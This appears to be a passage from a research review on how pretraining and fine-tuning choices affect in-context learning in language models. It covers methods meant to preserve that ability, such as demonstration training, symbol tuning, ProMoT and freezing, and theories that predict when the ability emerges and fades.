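Longer pretraining may make models more sensitive to fine-tuning because the learning rate falls, rather than directly because they see more tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this leaves a model in a sharper region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do more harm. Later OLMo checkpoints had both seen more tokens and reached a lower learning rate, so comparing checkpoints cannot separate the two explanations. Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in every run of their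 small models. Longer pretraining still increased sensitivity, but the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates.

Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, higher rates caused larger changes in the models' internal representations and larger drops in their scores on general tasks.

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned successive OLMo-1B checkpoints on one task at a time and tested each on other tasks with four demonstrations in the prompt. Fine-tuning on a classification task cut scores on text-generation tasks by 61.4% on average, and the loss did not depend on the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning on a generation task left classification scores almost unchanged, but the base model was no better than guessing at classification, so those scores could not fall much further.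 On some tasks, later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning even though the base model's own score had stopped improving.

Sun and Dredze's result is the closest of these to a test of in-context learning because the prompts included four demonstrations. A model that had learned to classify often failed to write a summary or a question even when given examples. Without corresponding zero-shot scores, it is hard to tell whether the model ignored the examples or had become worse at writing. Springer and colleagues measured general benchmarks and perplexity, which cannot distinguish between these explanations either. A clearer test would be to fine-tune successive checkpoints in the same way and compare how well they learn unrelated or flipped labels from examples in the prompt.

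The method of fine-tuning may matter as much as the length of pretraining. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on a new task. Forgetting increased as the model's answer probabilities on the new task moved further from the base model's, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions closer to the base model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, across several models and tasks. It measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on other tasks, so its results do not show whether reinforcement learning also protects a model's ability to learn from demonstrations.

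## Which training methods preserve or strengthen in-context learning?

The most direct way to protect in-context learning (ICL) during fine-tuning is to put demonstrations in the training prompts. This can make a model better at learning new tasks if the training covers many tasks, but the benefit of training on a single task seems to stay largely within that task. Other methods restrict how fine-tuning changes the weights, or make it harder for the model to memorise. Researchers have tested few of these methods with unrelated or flipped labels, so it is often unclear whether they protect task learning or only task recognition.

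### Practice at learning from demonstrations

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, trained GPT-2 Large, a model with 770 million parameters, specifically to learn from demonstrations. They collected 142 tasks, such as question answering and text classification, and divided them so that no test task appeared in training. Each training prompt holds k worked examples from one task and one more input from the same task. The model learns to supply the missing answer by minimising

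−log P(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁).

At test time the prompt has the same form, with 16 demonstrations of a new task.

When the training tasks had plenty of data and the test tasks had little, the model trained with demonstrations scored 43.3 on average, compared with 38.2 for the original GPT-2 with demonstrations. A model trained on the same tasks but without demonstrations in training or testing scored 35.6. The gain nearly vanished when the training and test tasks were of different kinds. After training on tasks other than classification, the model scored 38.1 on classification, compared with 37.4 for the original.

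A variant that predicts the input from the answer generalised better. It classifies a text by picking the label that makes the text most probable. Training it on tasks other than classification still raised its classification score from 46.3 to 50.6.

*Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (2021) used almost the same training objective but added an instruction to each prompt. *In-context Learning Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used such prompts to transfer in-context learning ability from a large model to a small one. The small model learned to match the large model's answer probabilities, both on prompts with demonstrations and on ordinary text. In one set-up, it kept 91.4% of the large model's performance with 93% fewer parameters.

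Training on other tasks did not fully replace training on the target task. GPT-2 Large scored 58.7 when Huang and colleagues trained it only on other tasks, compared with 63.9 when they trained it on 32 examples from each target task, with demonstrations in the prompts.

### Labels without their usual meaning

A model can often guess the task from labels such as "positive" and "negative" and ignore how the demonstrations use them. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed this shortcut from 22 classification datasets by deleting the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters, picked from about 30,000. They trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts from these modified datasets, with 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, then tested it on 11 new tasks with arbitrary labels it had not seen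 in training. The table shows accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model size | Usual labels with instructions | Arbitrary labels without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

The gains in the last column partly reflect practice on the same kind of prompt. Tasks on lists of numbers are better evidence of general improvement, because the training data contained only classification of ordinary text. In these tasks, the model had to work out a rule such as "remove the last element". Accuracy rose by 18.2 points in the smallest model, 11.1 in the middle one and 3.6 in the largest. The smallest model got worse with the usual labels, perhaps because it overfitted to the arbitrary ones.

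Symbol tuning also partly reversed Flan-PaLM's tendency to ignore flipped labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues scored answers against the flipped labels, so a higher score means the model followed the demonstrations. Scores rose by 26.5 to 34 points, to about the level of PaLM before instruction tuning or slightly above, but the average was still no better than random guessing. The models no longer consistently used the labels' usual meanings, but on most datasets they did not reliably use the flipped meanings either.

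Models needed more symbol tuning to override their priors and follow flipped labels than to learn arbitrary labels. When Wei, Hou and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction data with about 16% symbol-tuning data, they got most of the improvement with arbitrary labels, but the ability to follow flipped labels kept rising as that share increased. The variety of datasets also mattered, since tuning on only one or two could hurt performance with the usual labels.

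Like Spectrum Tuning, the method works by giving the model answers it cannot predict from memory. *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) applied it to speech, using class names such as "alpha" and "beta".

### Which demonstrations to train on

A developer may care about only one task but still want the model to use new examples, such as users' corrections, without retraining it. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and Li, 2025) found that fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt matched or beat both ordinary fine-tuning and prompting alone on the target task.

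The choice of demonstrations affects what the model learns to do with them. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian. They tested each language on general and specialised text, giving eight test sets and 32 combinations of model and test set. They included up to five example translations in each training prompt and, at test time, varied how closely the demonstrations resembled the sentence to translate.

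Models fine-tuned with random demonstrations translated about equally well whether or not the test prompt contained a similar sentence. When the prompt did contain a close match, they translated worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations. Random examples had seldom helped during training, so training did little to teach the models to use relevant ones.

Models trained on the most similar demonstrations used close matches well but were usually the weakest when the prompt had none. They sometimes copied an irrelevant answer. One model was asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil but repeated, word for word, the translation of a demonstration about a fire in an Iraqi prison.

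Malu and colleagues measured these habits during training. To test ICL, they put a paraphrase of the query and its correct translation among random demonstrations, and checked whether the model's output resembled the translations in the most relevant demonstrations. This score fell steadily in models trained on random demonstrations. To test copying, they shuffled the translations within the prompt and measured how closely the output matched a translation that belonged to an unrelated sentence. Models trained on similar demonstrations copied the most. Real prompts aren't shuffled this way, so the test shows a tendency to copy rather than how often models copy in normal use.

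Mixing the two kinds of demonstration largely solved both problems. Half of the training prompts had random demonstrations, a quarter had only similar ones, and a quarter had one similar example among random ones. In a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the query with the correct answer replaced one demonstration. The resulting models were among the best at every level of similarity. They also did well at writing database queries and converting requests in three languages into a formal representation.

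Combining prompts that contain only random examples with prompts that contain only similar ones may be enough. On the tasks where Malu and colleagues compared this simpler mixture with the full method, it worked as well at low and medium similarity. The full method did better on close matches, but only because it included paraphrases. Without them, it had no advantage, so these tests do not show a separate benefit from mixing similar and random examples within one prompt.

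All of these tests used the task the models had trained on, so they do not show whether such training preserves the ability to learn other tasks. An experiment by Wang, Si and colleagues suggests that it may not.

### Keeping the answer format out of the weights

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) traced much of the damage from fine-tuning to the format of the answers. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter mT5 model on RTE, where every answer was "True" or "False". After only 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, each asked with one demonstration in the prompt.

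To find out when the model learned this format, they shuffled the RTE labels, which kept the format but removed the relation between inputs and answers. At the start of fine-tuning, the real and shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, so the model had learned the format before most of the task.

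ProMoT stores the task's format outside the model's weights. The first stage trains only a soft prompt, a series of 100 vectors placed before the input. The second stage keeps the soft prompt fixed and trains the model's weights. Since the soft prompt already produces the right format, less of it has to be trained into the weights. Users can remove the soft prompt when they want to use the model for other tasks.

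The table shows mT5's scores with one demonstration in the prompt. The averages cover eight tasks.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Average | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |
| RTE | Trivia | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| English to French | Average | 17.5 | 9.2 | 18.9 |
| English to French | Trivia | 17.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| English to French | English to German | 4.0 | 0.7 | 15.5 |
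| English to French | News summaries | 6.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE lowered the average score only slightly because two of the eight tasks also had true-or-false answers. Scores on the other six were close to zero. ProMoT prevented most of this loss, though not for summaries after training on translation. In PaLM 8B, the average still fell from 26.1 to 22.4 when ProMoT was used to train on French, compared with 17.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

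These scores combine several abilities. The improvement in German probably came from better translation in general, not from better use of the demonstration. Going from one demonstration to four raised the average by just over one point in the original model and in both models fine-tuned on RTE. The results are therefore better evidence that ProMoT keeps a model flexible about format than that it preserves its ability to learn new rules.

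Wang, Si and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning with an RTE demonstration in every training prompt. The model still scored almost zero on trivia, translation and summaries, so demonstrations from a single task evidently do not stop a model from applying that task's format to other tasks. Adding a demonstration to ProMoT's training gave the best average score of all. Training the soft prompt and the weights at the same time also failed, so ProMoT depends on learning the format first.

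### Freezing and anchoring

A simpler precaution is to freeze part of the model, as in value-matrix tuning, which *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* recommends. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on instruction data for 5,000 steps with the attention weights frozen, the MLPs frozen, or nothing frozen.

The test of in-context learning used two classes of text, with the labels A and B assigned to the classes at random in each of 480 prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 0.669 with correctly labeled demonstrations, 0.363 with swapped labels, and 0.492 with no demonstrations. The difference between the correct-label and swapped-label scores, 0.306, shows how much the model relied on the pairing of inputs and labels.

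| Llama-2-7B | Gap between correct and swapped demonstrations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.306 | 0.231 to 0.379 |
| Attention frozen | 0.302 | 0.235 to 0.371 |
| MLPs frozen | 0.275 | 0.206 to 0.346 |
| Nothing frozen | 0.188 | 0.115 to 0.260 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed more than a third of the gap. Freezing the attention weights preserved nearly all of it, which fits the idea that changes to attention cause the damage. Freezing the MLPs still preserved most of the gap even though attention could change, so limiting the total change may matter as much as protecting a particular part of the model. Each result comes from one training run, and the intervals before and after ordinary fine-tuning overlap slightly.

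The choice of labels also affected the gap more than fine-tuning did. Before fine-tuning, the gap was 0.304 with "foo" and "bar" and 0.537 with X and Y. Comparisons of training methods therefore have to use the same labels.

Anchoring lets every weight change but adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. He and Hu anchored the attention patterns, the output probabilities or the weights themselves. All three versions scored between 0.363 and 0.383 on MMLU, close to the original model's 0.371. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.375, so there was no loss for anchoring to prevent. Their random-label results cover only models without an anchor, so they don't show whether anchoring protects in-context learning.

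Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. Anchoring the weights helped in Luo and colleagues' small transformers, but *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that common safeguards did little to protect what language models had gained from post-training. With safeguards such as penalties on changes to outputs or weights, low learning rates, updates to fewer parameters and replay of old data, the models lost about as much as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. These results concern post-training abilities in general, not ICL specifically.

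### A measure that improved while the model got worse

Since demonstrations affect an answer only through attention, a developer might try to preserve ICL by training a model to react strongly to them. He and Hu tested this with a measure of how far attention shifts when the demonstrations change. For each question they prepared two prompts with four demonstrations, one with matched answers and one with mismatched answers. They then calculated

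S = average of ‖a(matched) − a(mismatched)‖,

where a lists how much attention a head pays from the last token to every token in the prompt. The average covers all heads in layers 8 to 16 and all the test prompts. Since each list adds up to one, the distance cannot exceed √2, or about 1.414. It reaches that limit only if each head puts all its attention on one token in the first prompt and on a different one in the second.

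Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the usual loss minus 0.05 · S, which rewards a larger shift in attention, raised S from 0.516 to 1.413, almost its maximum. On a held-out set of multiple-choice questions, however, the difference in accuracy between matched and mismatched demonstrations stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.010. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.371 to 0.279, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. With 240 MMLU questions, the standard error is about 0.03, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

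The training changed what the heads attended to, but not in a useful way. Before training, a head's most-attended token in the matched prompt was a label 58% of the time. Afterwards this fell to 26%, and attention concentrated on punctuation, formatting and other words in the demonstrations. This happened because the measure rewards any change in attention, even a shift from one comma to another, whether or not the new target contains useful information.

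He and Hu also tried rewarding the shift mainly when matched demonstrations raised the probability of the right answer. This helped little, since the measure still reached 1.397 and MMLU accuracy fell to 0.283.

The question-answering test could hardly have detected damage to ICL, because the gap was also close to zero (0.005 to 0.035) in the models trained without the attention reward. On the random-label test, the model with the attention reward had a gap of 0.352 (confidence interval 0.292 to 0.413), the largest of any fine-tuned model. The interval lies entirely above the one for ordinary fine-tuning.

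Rewarding attention shifts may therefore have preserved the simple skill of matching inputs to arbitrary labels, even as the model became much worse at answering exam questions. He and Hu conclude that developers should check an attention measure against the model's behaviour before training on it. Their two behavioural tests disagree enough that using only one would not be sufficient.

### Making words harder to memorise

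The remaining approach changes what the model can store during training. L2 regularisation, for example, kept ICL from fading in Singh and colleagues' small transformers. However, *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) found that L2 regularisation does not protect the ability to handle unfamiliar words.

A reader can tell from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun without having seen the word before. To test whether models can do the same, Anand and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the nouns and adjectives in such sentences with random numbers. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the model uses its context, so a random one carries no stored information about the word. They trained a simple classifier to predict the part of speech from the model's internal representations.

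In MultiBERTs, a set of BERT-style models with public checkpoints, accuracy on the random words rose early in training and then fell to chance. The models kept using context for longer with familiar words, but they relied increasingly on information stored in their weights. When a sentence put a familiar noun where an adjective belonged, later checkpoints were more likely than earlier ones to classify it as a noun. Anand and colleagues also found the decline on random words in Pythia-1.4B, so models that predict the next token can lose this narrow form of ICL too.

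They reproduced the loss in a small model trained on artificial sentences. Given "dog is happy" and the query "dog", for example, the model had to produce "happy dog dog", while an adjective as the query required a different pattern. The model could recognise "dog" as a noun from its position or from memory. One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective, which limited how well memory alone could work. Without such ambiguous words, the model never learned to use position.

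Resetting all embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps prevented the loss of in-context learning. Each reset erased what the embeddings had stored about the words, so only strategies that used the sentence kept working. With enough training, the model became nearly perfect on words it had never seen, however skewed the word frequencies were. But it could no longer memorise common words.

Anand and colleagues therefore stopped the resets after a set number of steps and let training continue normally. The model then memorised common words and used context for rare and unseen ones. Stopping the resets later made the model rely more on context for common words too, while stopping very early only sometimes preserved its ability to use context. Developers can thus roughly control which strategy the model uses by choosing when to stop the resets.

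A related method worked when fine-tuning GPT-2 Large. At each step, it gave random embeddings to about 10% of the tokens in the training text, then restored the original embeddings after the update. After 2,000 steps, the model was much better at completing simple logical arguments about unseen words and about as good as before on familiar ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not produce this improvement. However, the tests used new words in familiar structures, not new rules, and no one has yet shown that resets work in large-scale pretraining.

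### What the methods cost

Most of these methods add little to the compute needed to pretrain a large model, but some need much more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. The table lists the main drawbacks found in the experiments. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

| Method | Extra data or compute | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *MetaICL* | Up to 61 training tasks, and k extra examples to read for every answer learned | Little gain on unfamiliar kinds of task in the basic version |
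| Symbol tuning | 22 datasets, and roughly 70 chip-hours for 8 billion parameters or 3,100 for 540 billion | 6 to 7 points lower with the usual labels in the smallest model |
| Mixed demonstrations | 25 minutes of searching for similar examples and 1.2 hours of paraphrasing, for 50,000 training prompts | No clear loss on the target task |
| ProMoT | Up to 5,000 steps for the soft prompt before 1,000 steps for the model | Higher than ordinary fine-tuning on three of four target tasks, 0.5 BLEU lower on French |
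| Anchoring attention | 25% more time per step, and 13 GB of memory for a copy of the original 7-billion-parameter model | No clear change on MMLU |
| Embedding resets | A search for the best interval and stopping point | A drop after each reset, and no memorised words if the resets never stop |

Symbol tuning requires much less training than instruction tuning. The 8- and 62-billion-parameter models trained for 4,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for their instruction tuning. Longer symbol tuning might not have helped, since the largest model got worse after 1,000 steps.

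The safest way to preserve in-context learning is to freeze the model's weights and train only a soft prompt, because removing the prompt restores the original model exactly. However, this can perform much worse on the target task than ordinary fine-tuning. In Wang, Si and colleagues' experiments, mT5 scored only 2.5 BLEU lower on French with a soft prompt than with fine-tuning, but PaLM 8B scored 13.6 instead of 33.0.

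Methods that teach a model to use demonstrations also require users to supply them in each prompt. ProMoT or freezing part of the model is a better fit for developers who fine-tune to avoid this, because the model can do its main task without demonstrations and use them only for other tasks.

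## Can the effect of a training decision be predicted?

In small synthetic models, researchers can predict whether in-context learning (ICL) will appear and roughly when it will fade, usually after fitting a formula to similar runs. For full language models, the best forecast predicts only when induction heads will form. No published method appears to predict how a given instruction-tuning mixture will affect ICL.

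### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer the most detailed theory. They trained small transformers on a fixed pool of D tasks from one of three families:

- **Urns.** Each urn holds a different mix of ball types. The model sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next.
- **Regression.** The model works out a hidden vector from pairs of inputs and outputs, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.
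- **Classification.** The context lists items with labels, and the query is a noisy version of one of those items.

Each family has two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor, M, is ideal when the task comes from the training pool. The generalising predictor, G, is ideal when the task could be any from the distribution that produced the pool. In regression, M is the dMMSE predictor and G is ridge regression. For the urns, suppose there are eight types of ball and 5 of the 12 balls drawn so far were red. G adds one to the count of every type, so red gets a probability of 6/20, or 30%. M averages the share of red balls in the training urns, giving more weight to urns that fit the 12 balls better.

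According to the theory, a trained transformer behaves like a mixture of the two:

prediction = p · M + (1 − p) · G.

The weight p depends on the number of training steps, N, and the number of tasks, D. The log-odds η = log(p / (1 − p)) is easier to work with. It is zero when the predictors have equal weight and positive when M has more.

### From the log-odds to the time of fading

Wurgaft and colleagues derive η as if training were a way of weighing evidence for M against G:

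1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of M are the log-odds before any training plus the evidence from the training data.
2. Let ΔL be the average loss of G on the training tasks minus that of M. If the network made full use of every step, the evidence for M after N steps would be N · ΔL.
3. Networks learn less efficiently than this. Their loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, with a remaining excess of about A/nᵅ after n steps. Adding up this excess over N steps gives a total proportional to N¹⁻ᵅ, so the theory replaces N with γN¹⁻ᵅ, where γ is a constant.
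4. Before training, the network favours simple solutions. A predictor that takes K bits to describe has a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power −Kᵝ, where β controls how heavily complexity counts.

The result is

η = γ N¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − P, with P = ln 2 · (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ).

P, the complexity penalty on memorising, grows with the number of tasks because M has to store them all, while G stores none. True descriptive complexity cannot be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and its stored data with four standard compression programs and used the smallest result.

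ICL of new tasks fades when M overtakes G. Setting η to zero gives γ N¹⁻ᵅ ΔL = P, so the crossover comes at

N* = (P / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so halving the loss advantage of memorising quadruples the time to fading. The table shows the weight on M for the invented values γ = 1 and P = 10.

| Training steps | Weight on M when ΔL = 0.1 | Weight on M when ΔL = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
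| 2,500 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 22,500 | 99.3% | 8% |
| 40,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Adding tasks to the pool raises P and lowers ΔL, because a larger pool is closer to the full distribution. The time to fading should therefore grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. With very few tasks, memorising can be both simpler and more accurate than generalising, so the model never goes through a generalising phase. If the pool is very large, M and G make almost the same predictions, so ΔL is close to zero and the crossover may take longer than any practical training run.

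### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the theory on 72 maps. Each map covers 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, followed throughout training, and the maps differ in task family, context length, number of dimensions and network size. For each map they fitted only α, β and γ, without needing the networks' weights. They used 80% of the combinations of N and D for fitting and kept the rest for testing.

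| Task family | Match with the transformer's predictions | Correlation of p with the transformer's relative distance to M and G |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The correlations in the last column are the stronger evidence. Where M and G nearly agree, a mixture of them will match the transformer well even with the wrong weight. The relative distance measures where the transformer's behaviour lies between M and G, and the researchers did not fit the formula to it directly.

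All three parameters mattered. Without α, the formula made memorisation happen much too fast, and without β, it penalised complexity too heavily. But the held-out conditions came from the same grids as the fitted ones, so predicting them mostly tests whether the formula can fill gaps between known conditions. A developer would have to train many models of the same kind before using the formula, because the fitted values change with the network. For example, β fell as the MLP layers became wider, so wider networks memorised more readily. In Singh and colleagues' character experiments, wider models kept ICL for longer, but width there meant the size of each token's representation. Neither result gives a general rule for how model size affects fading.

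### Where the predictions drift

The formula does not apply at the very start of training, when the network resembles neither M nor G. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore begin their comparison once a mixture of the two describes the network reasonably well.

Predictions also become less accurate late in training. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards M before they had fully memorised the tasks, although the formula predicts that p should approach 1. Lowering the learning rate during training (annealing) brought some runs closer to the predicted path. The researchers used annealing to test the time to fading in the urn task, with runs of up to 10 million steps. Fading time did grow faster than the number of tasks, but the last two crossovers came later than predicted because the effect of annealing wore off.

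Annealing was also sensitive to small changes. In regression, it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak but not when the learning rate took 5,000. The formula has no term for annealing, which is a serious gap for practical forecasting because developers of language models routinely anneal the learning rate.

Compressed code size is also evidently an imperfect measure of how complex a solution is for a transformer. In three classification conditions, the compressed code for M and G was about the same size, yet the transformers strongly tended to memorise when there were few items. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of G by five in those conditions to get a good fit.

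The theory also conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the task-diversity threshold, further training moves models towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such models moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but approached the memorising one faster. They suspect that fading would eventually happen at every level of diversity they tested, though they did not train long enough to see it.

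### A race between two parts of the network

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) explain when in-context learning (ICL) emerges by how fast different parts of a network learn. Their transformer had one attention layer followed by an MLP. It was given 100 labelled items, one of which matched the query, and had to predict the query's label. It could do this by memorising the labels or by copying the matching item's label. ICL appeared reliably only when the training set had well over 10,000 items.

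In a simplified version of the network, the MLP memorises, the attention head copies, and the network adds their scores. Two numbers describe the attention head. Its sharpness, s, controls how strongly it focuses on the matching item, and its strength, w, controls how strongly it passes on that item's label.

Both parts learn from the same errors. As the MLP memorises more labels, it leaves less error for the attention head to learn from. Nguyen and Reddy express this as a kind of clock,

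I(t) = 2 ∫ c(t) dt,

where c is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. While the MLP is guessing, c is one half and the clock runs at normal speed. It slows as the MLP improves. ICL appears when the clock reaches about

√(2π) · L · e^(−s₀),

where L is the number of items in the context and s₀ is the sharpness at the start of training. If the MLP memorises everything before then, the clock stops and ICL never appears.

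They trained MLPs separately on sets of 500 to 50,000 items and found that the final clock time grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7. Since the time needed for ICL is proportional to the context length L, the number of items needed for ICL should grow as L to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The measured exponent in the full transformer was 1.41, so doubling the context length multiplies the required number of items by about 2.7.

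This is a more demanding test than fitting a curve to the transformer itself, because the exponent came from a separate experiment. The theory still predicts only how the threshold changes. Predicting the threshold itself requires a constant that the theory leaves out and researchers would have to measure.

The calculation also shows why some effects are hard to predict for a single run. The time needed for ICL depends exponentially on the initial sharpness, s₀, so a difference of only 0.7 in s₀ doubles that time. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold that differed only in their random starting point, and most acquired ICL either fairly early or not at all. Near a threshold, a forecast can therefore give only the probability that a particular run will acquire ICL.

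A small change in the data also had a large effect. Normally, one label was slightly more common than the other in each context, and the query's label was more likely to be the more common one, which gave the attention head a weak early signal. The theory predicted that ICL would often fail to develop if every context had equal numbers of both labels, and experiments with about 20 networks at each dataset size confirmed this.

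In this theory, ICL fades only if the weights are penalised. Once ICL has developed, the attention head is useful only for queries that the MLP has not fully memorised. As the MLP slowly improves, the benefit of a large w shrinks, and the penalty pulls w towards zero. Without a penalty, w keeps growing and ICL stays. In the transformer, ICL faded when the researchers penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP. A penalty on all the weights also makes memorising harder, which may explain why Singh and colleagues could use one to prevent fading. Nguyen and Reddy caution that the effects of such a penalty are hard to separate.

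In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, slowing the induction circuit raised the number of tasks needed for it to form, which supports the idea of a race. But the assumption that the two parts are independent fails in some networks. In the two-layer transformers studied by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, ICL and the strategy that replaced it shared a layer, so learning one could speed up the other.

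### A complexity penalty that grows with training

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a different branch of statistics to reach a formula similar to that of Wurgaft and colleagues. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on regression with pools of up to 32,768 tasks. Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising predictor, while those trained on 362 or more stayed near ridge regression.

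In their theory, the log-odds of the memorising solution after n samples are roughly

n · (ℓ_G − ℓ_M) − (λ_M − λ_G) · log n,

where ℓ is the loss of each solution and λ is its local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures complexity by how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from the solution. It works like a count of the parameters that the solution really uses. If memorising is more accurate but more complex, the penalty can dominate at first, and the loss advantage wins later because n grows faster than log n.

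The theories of Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues give the same explanation for why the general solution comes first and why more tasks delay fading, but they differ in how fast the evidence and the penalty grow. In Carroll and colleagues' theory, if the difference in λ is 100 times the difference in loss, the crossover comes at about 650 samples. Halving the difference in loss moves it to about 1,460, or 2.25 times as many. In Wurgaft and colleagues' theory, the same change multiplies the time by four when α is 0.5. Experiments could in principle distinguish the two theories, but Carroll and colleagues treat their formula only as a qualitative guide. It describes ideal Bayesian inference, and n samples do not correspond exactly to training steps.

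The measurements partly support the explanation. As the number of tasks grew, the loss advantage of memorising shrank and the estimated complexity of the memorising models rose. It passed the complexity of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where temporary generalisation first appeared. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate stopped rising, perhaps because the transformers only approximated the ideal memorising predictor.

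The formula also implies that models should always end up memorising, but those above the threshold never switched away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be limited capacity, too little training, networks losing the ability to change late in training, or a real difference between Bayesian inference and the way networks learn, but they could not decide between these. Nguyen and Reddy found that their MLP could memorise every dataset they tested, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why their networks generalised.

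| Theory | Why ICL appears first | Why it fades | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | The general solution is simpler | The lower loss of memorising outweighs a fixed penalty | Three parameters fitted to each map |
| Carroll and colleagues | The general solution is simpler | The lower loss outweighs a slowly growing penalty | Direction of changes in loss and complexity |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Attention learns before the MLP has removed the error | A weight penalty weakens attention once the MLP has memorised enough | Exponents predicted from separate experiments |

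What a developer should do depends on which theory is right. If Nguyen and Reddy are right, changing which weights the penalty applies to could prevent in-context learning from fading without any change to the data. The other two formulas have no separate term for which weights are penalized, so they would reflect the change only after researchers remeasured or refitted their quantities.

The number of tasks at the threshold in one experiment is also a poor guide to the number in another. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, while Carroll and colleagues found one between 128 and 362, although both used eight dimensions and 16 examples. The two studies define the threshold differently and use different networks and amounts of training.

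### What the training data alone imply

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, ignore the course of training and ask how much context should help a fully trained model. The lowest possible average loss at position ℓ is

h_ℓ = −⟨log Q(x_ℓ | x₁, …, x_ℓ₋₁)⟩,

where Q is the true distribution of the training data and the brackets mean an average over sequences. A model that reaches the minimum total loss must reach this value at every position. If the statistics of the data do not depend on position, h_ℓ can only fall or stay the same as the context grows.

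Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. Before the first flip, an ideal model gives heads a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.69. If the first flip is heads, the first coin is now 90% likely, and the probability of another heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected loss falls to 0.47. With more flips, it approaches 0.33, the expected loss when the coin is known.

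Riechers and colleagues calculated such curves for several artificial data sources, and the losses of trained transformers converged to them. For independent flips of a single known coin, the loss did not improve with context. For other sources, it stopped falling after one token or after five, or declined gradually without ever quite levelling off. For a very large number of coins with evenly spread biases, the loss exceeded its final level by about 1/(2ℓ), where ℓ is the context length, so the excess halves each time the context doubles.

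Their results also show how other data in the mixture can affect ICL on one task. They trained a model on many coins and tested it on a fair one. The model's loss first rose, because a few chance heads or tails made a biased coin seem more likely, and fell only after enough flips. A different set of training coins would have given a different loss curve for the same fair coin.

This theory needs no fitted parameters, but it applies only to tasks from the training distribution and to models that have reached the lowest loss. Riechers and colleagues leave the path of training before convergence to future work. With a fixed pool of coins, the ideal model is M, the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues' models above the threshold did not reach that solution, so they would not follow the curve exactly.

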